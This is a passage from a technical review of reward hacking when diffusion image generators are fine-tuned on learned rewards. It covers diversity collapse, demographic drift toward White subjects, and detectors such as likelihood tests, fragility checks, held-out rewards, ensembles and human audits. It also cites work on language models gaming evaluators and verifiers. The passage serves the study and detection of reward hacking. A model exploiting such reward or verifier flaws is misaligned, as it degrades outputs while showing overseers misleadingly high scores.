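Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, measured how diverse images remain after reward training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts with Aesthetic Score as the reward, and measured diversity as the average LPIPS distance between images. LPIPS compares two images' neural-network features and is higher when the images look more different. Lee and colleagues also scored the images with ImageReward, which was not used in training. DRaFT is Clark and colleagues' reward-gradient method, TDPO is a reinforcement-learning method designed to limit overoptimisation, and DAV is Lee and colleagues' own method.

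| Model | Aesthetic Score | Diversity (LPIPS) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

The results for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation. Diversity had already fallen by more than a quarter by then, so a drop in diversity may be an early warning of over-optimisation. Example images from both models had repetitive backgrounds.

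But lower diversity does not always mean lower quality. DAV's diversity fell by 18%, but its ImageReward score was slightly higher than the base model's. The ImageReward scores of DDPO and DRaFT varied widely across three training runs, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.64, so the drops in their average scores are uncertain. The drops in diversity were much larger than the variation between runs.

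### Shifted demographics

The demographics of the people shown in a batch can also change. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimised the input noise of three fast generators for several rewards, using ReNO, a method for one-step generators. The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". Because the generators produce little demographic variety for such prompts, the researchers first searched for noise that produced images of people from different demographic groups. They then optimised that noise and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed.

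Their classifier compared each image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of portraits of people who had stated their own race. They also ran a control that rewarded only the amount of high-frequency detail, which is calculated with a formula that uses no training data. The table below shows how many images from each group the classifier labelled White after optimisation.

| Reward | Asian before | Black before | Latino before | White before |
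|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 96.7% |
| CLIP score | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 78.4% |
| Aesthetic Score | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 63.6% |
| High-frequency detail (control) | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 90.3% |

These percentages imply that, across all 1,800 images, the share labelled White rose from 62% to 95% under HPS but stayed almost the same, at 61%, under the control. The search may have found unstable noise, from which any optimisation would drift back to the generator's most common output. This could explain some of the changes, but not the large difference between HPS and the control.

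The classifier and HPS both derive from CLIP, so some of the apparent shift could come from encoder error. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because ImageReward is built on BLIP and shows nearly the same pattern. The classifier also labelled more than 39% of the female subjects as male after optimisation for ImageReward.

A single-image detector would probably miss this shift, since a portrait of a White doctor is an ordinary image. It might even score the optimised images as more ordinary than the originals, because base models already tend to produce such portraits. Counting labels across a batch is more effective. If the expected share is 62%, a batch of 50 should contain about 31 images labelled White, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If the share rose to 95%, the batch would contain about 47, clearly outside the normal range.

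Some of the changes were visible in single images. Abdel Magid and colleagues also optimised for prompts that specified race and gender, and measured how often a classifier labelled the images as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. With PickScore, this rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Skin exposure rose more than twice as much for women as for men.

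Attractiveness and age are worth tracking as well as race and gender. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) altered 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 face images. For four of five human preference models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score (0.68 for HPSv2.1 and 0.64 for PickScore). They report that generation aligned with such models makes faces younger and more feminine, and can override a prompt that asks for an unattractive face. A batch containing only attractive young faces is anomalous, even though each face is ordinary on its own.

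### Likelihood and smooth images

If the base model can assign a probability to every image, it seems natural to flag the improbable ones. Unlike the tests on input noise, this works when training has changed the weights, provided that the developer computes the probability with the original base model. A diffusion model does not give the likelihood directly, but its denoising errors provide a bound:

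$$-\log p_\theta(x\mid c) \le \sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The developer adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the image $x$, runs the network on the noisy version $x_t$ with the prompt $c$, and measures the error in the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$. The developer then adds up the errors at different noise levels, using the weights $w_t$. A high total suggests that the image is improbable.

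This detector has a well-known failure. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs like the training images.

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2020) traced much of this failure to image complexity. An ideal code based on the model stores an image with probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a higher likelihood means a shorter code. A smooth, simple image takes few bits under almost any model, so its likelihood is high even if the model would practically never generate it.

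Black and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files and got smooth animals without backgrounds, and Ba and colleagues saw blurry images after training on CLIP score. Both exploits could produce images with a higher likelihood than good images. Likelihood should be better at detecting the fine noise caused by optimising for ImageReward, but total variation also detects this noise and takes much less compute.

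Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the size of the image under an ordinary compression program:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits, and a high $S$ is anomalous. Suppose an ordinary photograph needs 3.0 bits per colour value under the model and 4.0 as a PNG file, so $S$ is −1.0. A plain grey image needs 0.8 bits under the model and 0.3 as a PNG, so $S$ is 0.5. The grey image has the higher likelihood, but the corrected score flags it because the model describes it less efficiently than PNG does.

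Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a different correction in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). Their test compares the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of $M$ images with the average $\hat H$ for ordinary images, and flags large differences in either direction:

$$\Big|\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\,\Big| > \text{threshold}$$

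The test can be applied to a single image ($M=1$), but larger batches reveal smaller shifts. If ordinary images average 3.0 bits per value with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single image at 2.7 is unremarkable, but an average of 2.7 over 25 independent images is three standard errors too low. As with JPEG file size, changes that cancel in the total can still go undetected.

Diffusion models allow more detailed versions of these tests. A developer can compare the denoising error at each noise level with that of reference images, instead of summing the errors across levels. Errors at low noise levels depend mostly on fine detail, and those at high levels on layout. A developer can also add a moderate amount of noise to the image, let the base model remove it, and measure how much the image has changed. The base model should tend to replace details it would not have produced. Smooth images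 are easy to denoise and reconstruct, so they remain a problem for both methods, and a detector should again flag unusually low errors as well as high ones.

The prompt can provide a further check. Many diffusion models can also run with an empty prompt, so a developer can compute

$$\log p(x\mid c) - \log p(x)$$

A smooth image has a high likelihood in both terms, so the effect of complexity largely cancels. For the prompt "black duck", the difference should be lower for a white duck than for a black one. These tests run the network many times per image, which takes about as much compute as generating the image again. There seem to be no published AUROC values for any of them on reward-optimised images, so their usefulness here is inferred from other kinds of anomaly.

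### *MIRA*'s drift measure

*MIRA* uses a quantity related to likelihood to limit reward hacking during noise optimisation. Because closeness in noise does not guarantee closeness in images, its penalty is meant to approximate the KL divergence between the images that the optimised noise $z$ produces and those that the original noise $z_0$ produces. This divergence is too hard to compute for images, so *MIRA* derives a substitute from the denoising steps:

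$$W' \approx \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\big(\lVert s(x_t\mid z_0)\rVert^2-\lVert s(x_t\mid z)\rVert^2\big)\Big]$$

The average is over the sequences of noisy images $x_t$ that $z$ leads to, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise added at each step. The score $s$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $x_t$. For a Gaussian step, the length of $s$ is the distance between $x_t$ and the network's predicted mean, divided by $\sigma_t^2$.

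The formula is a difference between two squared lengths, so it can be negative, whereas a KL divergence cannot. These facts are consistent if both lengths refer to the same $x_t$, because then only the average over samples must be non-negative. Suppose the means predicted from $z$ and $z_0$ are $d$ standard deviations apart at some step. A single sample then contributes $d^2/2 + d\,g$, where $g$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the average is $d^2/2$. With $d=1$, the average is 0.5 and about 31% of samples are negative. *MIRA* reports some small negative values and attributes them to sampling variance of this kind.

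The published algorithm, however, runs the sampler once from $z_0$ and stores the sum of the squared lengths, $S_0$. It then runs the sampler from $z$, computes a second sum $S$, and uses $S_0 - S$ as the penalty. The two sums come from different sequences of images, and each measures distances from its own sequence's means. Under the Gaussian formula with fresh noise, both sums have the same average however different the images are. $S_0 - S$ is therefore not a valid estimate of the KL divergence, and more samples would not necessarily remove its negative values.

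Another difficulty is that the penalty's justification as a bound on the KL divergence is weak, though the penalty may still be useful in practice. Each denoising step depends only on the current noisy image, the prompt and fresh noise. If a developer changes only the starting noise, every term after the first denoising step therefore cancels when both lengths refer to the same sequence. Only the difference between the two first steps remains, which is close to a constraint on the noise itself. *MIRA*'s experiments optimise the noise of every step. Once all the noise is fixed, each noise sequence produces exactly one image, and the KL divergence between two different single images is infinite.

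*MIRA* plots this measure over 50 optimisation steps, averaged over 45 animal prompts. It grew substantially for the noise optimisation of Tang and colleagues but stayed near zero for *MIRA*, as expected, since *MIRA* penalises this exact measure.

CMMD is a more independent check, though only at the end of optimisation. The distances from the base-model batch mentioned earlier are CMMD values: 0.281 for Tang and colleagues' method and 0.063 for *MIRA*. *MIRA* does not report the CMMD between two batches of ordinary base-model images, which would show how much of the 0.063 is sampling error.

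Images also stay close to ordinary ones more easily when they are optimised less. *MIRA* raised the average Aesthetic Score only from 5.37 to 5.65, while Tang and colleagues' method reached 9.04. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary images gave 6.11. A comparison at equal reward would show whether *MIRA* finds better images or mainly stops the optimiser from moving far from ordinary images.

In *MIRA*'s human study, volunteers saw two images for the same prompt in random order and chose the one they would rather receive, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against appearance. They could also choose neither or both. Either of these answers counted as half a win for each method.

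| Generator and reward | Compared with | *MIRA*'s win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Aesthetic Score | Tang and colleagues' method | 80.30% |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | Tang and colleagues' method | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo, HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

The first result is strong evidence that people preferred the images with less drift in that setting, but it does not show that CMMD can predict which individual images people will reject. The SDXL result is much less certain because the test used only 50 prompts. Even with many participants, differences between prompts could give the win rate a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so 55.75% is compatible with no preference. *MIRA* reports no CMMD for SDXL, so it is unclear whether the two methods also drifted by more similar amounts there.

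## What reward scores reveal and hide

A developer who optimises for a reward already scores every image, so computing statistics of those scores takes almost no extra computation and requires no image encoder or access to the noise. However, optimisation raises the score whether or not the images improve, so a rising average is equally consistent with success and reward hacking.

The score can also stay the same while the images visibly change. Pan and colleagues took generators they had trained on PickScore and scaled the velocities back to the base model's size at every sampling step. In one case the average reward was 0.869 before and after, and in three others it changed by at most 0.004. But the rescaled images had new artifacts, including over-sharpening and unnatural lighting.

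### Average, spread and shift

The simplest statistics are the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a batch's scores. A third is the shift of the whole distribution, which the KL divergence from a reference batch can measure. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, and the reference batch has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

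Moving the mean score by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5, and moving it by three gives 4.5. This divergence compares distributions of scores, whereas the usual training penalty compares the generators' distributions of images.

A shrinking spread of rewards can mean that the generator is repeating itself. It can also make reward hacking worse, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO*. Methods of the GRPO family, such as DanceGRPO, often subtract the group's average reward from an image's reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. When the standard deviation is small, this amplifies differences that may be meaningless. An image 0.001 above average in a group with a standard deviation of 0.001 is reinforced as strongly as an image 0.1 above average in a group with a standard deviation of 0.1.

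He and colleagues removed the division from a run that rewarded legible text. The text score was 0.92 instead of 0.93, and all five held-out rewards were slightly higher, though still below the base model's.

### Ba and colleagues' test of the three statistics

Ba and colleagues tested whether the mean, standard deviation and KL divergence of reward scores could detect hacking. They generated 50 images per prompt and scored them with ICT, CLIP, HPS and HP. For one prompt, they did this at five training steps. Human experts judged that hacking began at step 200 and that HPS had caused it.

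| Statistic | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ICT | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Mean CLIP | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| Mean HPS | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| Mean HP | 0.7792 | 0.7796 | 0.7802 | 0.7799 | 0.7804 |
| KL of ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| KL of CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
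| KL of HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| KL of HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

They concluded that these statistics show no reliable pattern. They saw nothing unusual in the means and standard deviations at step 200. They acknowledge that the KL divergence jumps there, but because it jumps for all four rewards at once, it cannot show which one is at fault.

They also compared three prompts at step 300, after hacking had begun, and found mean CLIP scores of 0.221, 0.142 and 0.296. They argue that the statistics are too unstable to support a detector because every training step uses different prompts, so they examined the images with a vision-language model instead.

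Their numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. The mean CLIP score fell at every step and ended 45% lower than it started. By step 200 it had fallen by about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence when four rewards are being monitored, but by step 300 it had fallen by nine. If the scores are normally distributed, a low CLIP score separates step-200 images from step-100 images with an AUROC of only about 0.64, but this rises to 0.90 at step 300 and above 0.99 at step 500. These calculations compare training steps, not images that people had judged good or bad. They suggest that the CLIP score works as a detector but is about 100 steps late.

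Differences between prompts are a problem for a fixed threshold, but a developer can compare each prompt's scores with earlier scores for the same prompt. Ba and colleagues already paused every 100 steps to inspect images, so they could have scored a fixed list of prompts at the same time. Their comparison of three prompts lacks earlier scores for two of them, so it can't show whether such a test would have worked.

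All four KL values are highest at step 200, when the experts saw hacking begin. This makes them look like better evidence for a detector, but the peak is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Between steps 200 and 300, the CLIP mean moved further from its starting point and its standard deviation fell from 0.042 to 0.032, yet the KL value dropped from 19.4 to 5.0. With the step-100 scores as the reference, the KL formula for bell curves gives values that rise steadily, from 0.12 at step 200 to 1.3 at step 300 and 4.8 at step 500.

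The peak could therefore come from a few extreme scores, which have a large effect on a KL estimate from 50 images. Another comparison supports this. One of the three prompts at step 300 has almost the same four means as the prompt in the table, so it is probably the same prompt with new images, yet its KL for CLIP is 13.2, against 5.0 in the table. The four peaks also aren't independent evidence, because all four rewards scored the same images.

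The experiment has no healthy run for comparison, and CLIP scores can fall while images improve. Ba and colleagues' final model beat the base model on CLIP score for only 43.6% of images, but people preferred it 76% of the time. A drop of 45% is a strong reason to inspect the images, unlike a drop of 2%.

Ba and colleagues are right that the scores could not have identified HPS as the cause, because the mean HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224 while ICT and HP rose. A developer looking for a suspicious rise would have blamed ICT or HP. The visible signs of HPS hacking are oversaturation and vertical stripes, which can both be measured from the pixels, but Ba and colleagues did not try any pixel statistics.

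### Joint domination and joint collapse

An average can rise because a few images improved greatly while most got worse. Ba and colleagues therefore propose two metrics that compare each image with a baseline image for the same prompt. One set of scores dominates another if it is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. With $\mathbf{R}_i$ for the $K$ scores of image $i$ and $\mathbf{R}_{i,b}$ for those of its baseline, the Joint Domination Rate and Joint Collapse Rate are

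$$\text{JDR}_K = \frac{\#\{i:\mathbf{R}_i \text{ dominates } \mathbf{R}_{i,b}\}}{N}, \qquad \text{JCR}_K = \frac{\#\{i:\mathbf{R}_{i,b} \text{ dominates } \mathbf{R}_i\}}{N}$$

The following table shows invented changes from the baseline for four images and three rewards.

| Image | HPS | CLIP | HP | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.004 | Joint domination |
| Harbour | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.001 | Neither |
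| Bridge | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.001 | Joint collapse |
| Market | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.001 | Neither |

All three rewards rise on average, but only one image in four improves on every one, so the JDR is 25%. The JCR is also 25%.

The JCR measures general deterioration rather than reward hacking. The harbour is the most suspicious image, with a large gain on HPS and losses elsewhere, but that gain means it can't count as a joint collapse, which requires the baseline to score at least as high on every reward. Ba and colleagues define a hacked image as one that beats every acceptable image for its prompt on some reward. If the baseline image is acceptable and the hacked reward is among those counted, no hacked image can be a joint collapse.

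In the published results, the model trained only on HPS beat the base model's HPS score on 88.3% of images, so its JCR could not exceed 11.7%, and it was in fact 3.1%. The model trained only on ICT, the reward that caused the least visible damage, had a higher JCR of 10.2%. A developer who treated a low JCR as a sign of safety would therefore have preferred the HPS model.

The JDR is more useful, because losses on other rewards lower it. In Ba and colleagues' training curves, it soon dropped when they optimised for a single reward. But it counts a trivial loss on one reward as heavily as a large one. For comparison, if training changed nothing and the four rewards varied independently, each image would have a 1 in 16 chance of beating its baseline on all of them, so the JDR would be about 6%. The ICT-trained model reached 7.7% and Ba and colleagues' own method 17.1%.

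### Do weaker reward models break sooner?

Ba and colleagues' run on all four rewards partly supports their hypothesis that weak reward models are easier to hack. CLIP and HPS, the two least accurate at predicting human choices, both failed, and training on ICT and HP alone was still stable at step 800.

However, HPS, the more accurate of the two, failed at step 200, while CLIP lasted until step 600. One run can't show whether a more accurate reward model lasts longer, especially since removing HPS and returning to step 100 changed the rest of the run.

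There is also reason to expect exceptions, because accuracy on a preference dataset measures how well a reward model judges ordinary images, while optimisation favours unusual images that the model scores too highly. A model can rank 88% of ordinary pairs correctly and still have an exploit that a generator finds quickly.

### Scores that change too easily

A developer can look for such exploits by changing an image slightly and scoring it again. A slight crop, a faint blur or a little noise should barely affect how much people like an image. If the score drops sharply, it probably depended on something that people don't value. With $T_1,\dots,T_m$ for the changes, a simple measure of fragility is

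$$F(x) = r(x) - \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m r(T_k(x))$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lighthouse picture has an HPS score of 0.34, which falls to 0.31 after a crop, 0.27 after a blur and 0.29 after added noise. Its fragility, the average drop, is 0.05. If base-model images lose 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the picture's fragility is four standard deviations above the base-model average. The comparison is necessary because blur makes good images worse too.

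Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured a worst-case version of fragility, which they call reward sharpness. It is the largest drop in reward that any pixel change $\epsilon$ smaller than $\rho$ can cause:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

They approximate it with one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. For a small step, the drop is about $\rho$ times the length of the reward gradient.

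One experiment trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with reward gradients and tracked sharpness, a measure of how fragile the training reward is. It used two held-out scores, PickScore and ImageReward, as proxies for human preference. Both tended to be lower when the training reward was more fragile, with sharpness having a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for a detector. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other. Kim and Sim also say they use a single step because it correlated better with the held-out scores than several steps did. Choosing it this way makes the correlation look stronger than it would on new data. They don't report whether sharp images are worse than other images from the same checkpoint.

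Their result also doesn't carry over directly to random changes. A reward model that takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colours receives 150,528 numbers per image, so a random change typically moves the score only about 1/388 as much as a change of the same length along the gradient. A test with random noise therefore needs much stronger noise than the worst-case test, and may still miss the fragile direction. Blur and cropping are more targeted, but there seem to be no published AUROC values for them on reward-hacked images.

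Some exploits would survive all these changes. An oversaturated image stays oversaturated after a crop, and lettering added to an image remains legible after a faint blur. The test seems best suited to detecting fine noise and similar patterns, although a reward model that shrinks its input may already have averaged these away.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tested a related idea on language models. They changed the format of an answer while keeping its meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and separately changed its content while keeping the format. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average losses in score, the test flags answers for which

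$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\varepsilon}$$

is high, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. On 1,200 answers with human labels, 74.2% of the flagged answers were gaming the evaluator, and the full detector, which combines this test with two other signals, found 78.6% of all such answers. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.734 in one table and 0.763 in another, against 0.687 for disagreement between several reward models.

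The content change sometimes raises the score, which can push $G$ outside its intended range of 0 to 1. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, the losses are 0.31 and −0.12, so $G$ is about 1.6. An image version would need changes that alter only the suspected exploit, such as a small reduction in saturation.

Changing the prompt is another option. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, scored each image against its own prompt $c_0$ and against similar prompts with different meanings, $c_1,\dots,c_m$. Their TextNorm score is

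$$r^X(x,c_0)=\frac{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^m e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.1 and that an image scores 0.9 for "two dogs", 0.8 for "three dogs" and 0.2 for "two cats". Its TextNorm score is 0.73. If it also scored 0.9 for "three dogs", this would drop to 0.50, because the reward model could not tell whether the number was right.

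If a visual exploit adds the same amount to an image's score for every prompt, the additions cancel in the TextNorm score. A raw reward that rises while the TextNorm score stays flat would therefore suggest that the generator is improving something unrelated to the prompt. The images may really have become more beautiful, so this pattern doesn't prove reward hacking.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, with three people judging whether each image matched its prompt. PickScore alone had an average AUROC of 0.764. TextNorm raised it to 0.780, and combining PickScore with ImageReward raised it to 0.822. The average fell to 0.641 with random alternative prompts, so the choice of alternatives matters a lot. The images came from the base model, so the test measured mistakes about ordinary images, not the detection of reward hacking. In separate experiments,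 models optimised for the TextNorm score won roughly twice as many human comparisons of text-image match as models optimised for the usual rewards.

### Why one reward model's record is not enough

Re-scoring images with the same reward model has a fundamental limit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study language models trained with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

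The reward, measured here as the verifier's acceptance rate, can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all answers at first and 10% of the accepted answers are hacks, so 45% of all answers are correct. If acceptance later rises to 80% but half the accepted answers are hacks, only 40% of all answers are correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot reveal this on its own. Their record is generous and includes every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier:

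1. In one world, every accepted answer is correct. In the other, some accepted answers are hacks.
2. Training depends on the verifier's verdicts and never on whether an answer is really correct.
3. Training therefore produces the same records with the same probabilities in both worlds.
4. Any monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often in both. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

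The same argument implies that even a monitor told that hacks exist is not guaranteed to identify them, because for any accepted answer there is a possible world in which that answer is wrong at least half the time. It also implies that no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

The experiments use simple decision problems and a language model, not image generators, but the central argument doesn't depend on text. If people's opinions of the images never enter the training, the reward scores cannot reflect those opinions.

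The record in the proof includes the answers themselves, so for images it would include the pixels. The proof allows any definition of correctness that fits the verifier, including one in which people prefer oversaturated pictures of lighthouses. It doesn't rule out the detectors described so far, because each adds an assumption from outside the record. For a pixel detector, the assumption is that images unlike the base model's are probably worse, and for a fragility test, it is that a slight blur shouldn't matter. The detectors work only as well as these assumptions hold.

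### What held-out rewards add

A held-out reward adds a different kind of outside information. It was trained on choices made by other people, or by the same people about other images, and the optimiser has not searched for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used scores from such rewards as a proxy for overoptimisation and called this cross-reward generalisation.

To compare rewards with different scales, a developer can divide each change by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that reward among base-model images:

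$$\text{gap} = \frac{\Delta r_{\text{optimised}}}{\sigma_{\text{optimised}}} - \frac{\Delta r_{\text{held-out}}}{\sigma_{\text{held-out}}}$$

If the optimised reward has risen by 2 standard deviations and the held-out reward has fallen by 0.5, the gap is 2.5. Whether the held-out reward rose or fell also matters. If it had risen by 0.5, the gap would still be 1.5, but this might only mean that the images improved less than the optimised reward suggests.

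He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium without a KL penalty, once on the accuracy of text in the images (OCR) and once on GenEval, which checks objects, counts and positions. The trained models produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

| Score | Base model | Trained on OCR | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
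| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| CLIP score | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |

Most held-out rewards fell in both runs, which revealed the problem. However, CLIP score rose slightly in the GenEval run, while HPSv3 fell by 31%. Both CLIP score and GenEval measure whether an image matches its prompt. A developer who checked only CLIP score would have seen an improvement.

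Ba and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT, another measure of text-image match, by 6.2%. HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%, though both were down by less than 0.1% at step 200. A held-out reward should therefore measure something different from the optimised one, and even then it may be slow to fall.

### Disagreement between reward models

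A developer with several reward models can measure how much they disagree on each image. Kim and colleagues subtract the variance of the models' TextNorm scores from the average, so that images on which the models disagree receive less reward. Variance is the same whichever model gives the low score, so the penalty also applies when the optimised reward is the lowest.

He and colleagues' measure considers only the suspicious direction. For each reward, they calculate an image's win rate $w$, the share of the batch that it beats. They then subtract the average win rate on the other rewards from the win rate on the optimised reward:

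$$U(x)=w\big(r_{\text{optimised}}(x)\big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K w\big(r_k(x)\big)$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on OCR, 30% on Aesthetic Score and 40% on ImageReward has $U = 0.95-0.35 = 0.60$, where 0.35 is the average of the last two win rates. If it beat 85% on Aesthetic Score and 75% on ImageReward, $U$ would be 0.15. The two extra rewards take little compute, and using win rates makes rewards with different scales comparable.

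He and colleagues used $U$ to decide which images to give a KL penalty. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough. In the OCR run, the text score still reached 0.92, while PickScore and HPSv3, which played no part in choosing the images, stayed at about the base model's level. This shows that $U$ is useful for training, but they did not compare it with human labels, so its AUROC and false-positive rate are unknown. Their example images have high OCR scores and low scores on other rewards, partly because of how $U$ selects images.

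$U$ ranks images only against others in the same batch, which limits its use as a monitor. Without ties, the average win rate is the same for every reward, so the average of $U$ is always zero, even if every image in the batch is ruined. Ranking new images against a stored set from the base model would remove this problem.

### Shared mistakes

Held-out rewards and ensembles fail when the reward models make the same mistake. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality $q$, an error $s$ that all the models share, and an error $e_k$ of its own. The difference between two scores is then

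$$r_1-r_2=(q+s+e_1)-(q+s+e_2)=e_1-e_2$$

The shared error cancels, so no measure of disagreement between the rewards can detect it. For example, suppose training lowers quality by 1 unit while raising the shared error by 2.5 and the optimised reward model's own error by 1.5. The optimised reward rises by 3 and the held-out reward by 1.5, even though the images have become worse.

Shared training data can cause such errors. Two reward models that learn from the same comparisons inherit the same annotators' tastes and the same gaps. If the dataset contains no images with extreme fine noise, neither model has learned to penalise it, and both must extrapolate. Different sets of comparisons can have the same gap if their images came from similar generators. A shared encoder adds to the problem. Kim and Sim warn that held-out rewards are meaningful only if one model is strong where another is weak.

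Nobody seems to have measured how much shared data weakens the check, for example by retraining one reward model on the same comparisons as the optimised model and another on separate ones. The clearest case of a shared mistake is still Li and colleagues' noisy images, which scored higher on both ImageReward and HPSv2.1. These models have different encoders, so different encoders alone are not enough to prevent shared mistakes.

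Ba and colleagues report a JDR of 48% on ICT and HP, but they trained on both rewards, and both came from the same research group's earlier work. Aesthetic Score, PickScore and ImageReward, which they did not train on, rose by 0.3% to 2.7%. These smaller gains are better evidence of improvement than the JDR, and the human preference for the images is better evidence than either.

Human judgement of a few images can correct errors that all the reward models share. Moya and colleagues call such checks audits, and prove that a correction based on them can reduce hacks and increase correct answers if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards hacks. Even a small audit is useful for monitoring. If 10% of the high-scoring images are hacked, a person who looks at 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one hacked image.

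## Learned detectors of visible artifacts

Structural artifacts need a detector that has learned what objects look like. A person who audits images will spot a sixth finger at once, but pixel statistics will not reveal it, because recognising the error requires information about how many fingers a hand has. The correct number of parts also depends on the object, since eight limbs are normal for an octopus but not for a dog.

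The easiest way to get this knowledge is to use an existing vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. This requires a few hundred labelled images and one model call per image, but far more computation than a pixel statistic. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations for each token it reads, and a large image can take up more than a thousand tokens, so one answer can need over 10 trillion operations, compared with a few million for total variation.

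### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built such a detector, ArtifactReward, after finding structural artifacts under every reward they trained on. It puts a yes/no question about each image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. The first version was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" An automatic procedure then improved it, using about 200 labelled images, some with artifacts and some without. According to Hong and colleagues' supplement, each round has four steps:

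1. Put every candidate question to the model for the labelled images, and record the probability $p_{\text{yes}}$ of "yes", normalised so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1.
2. Collect the errors, which are clean images with $p_{\text{yes}}$ above 0.5 and malformed images with $p_{\text{yes}}$ below 0.5.
3. Take small samples of these errors. For each sample, a language model works out what went wrong and rewrites the question.
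4. Score the old and new questions, keep the best few, and start the next round.

The score of a question adds up, over the labelled images,

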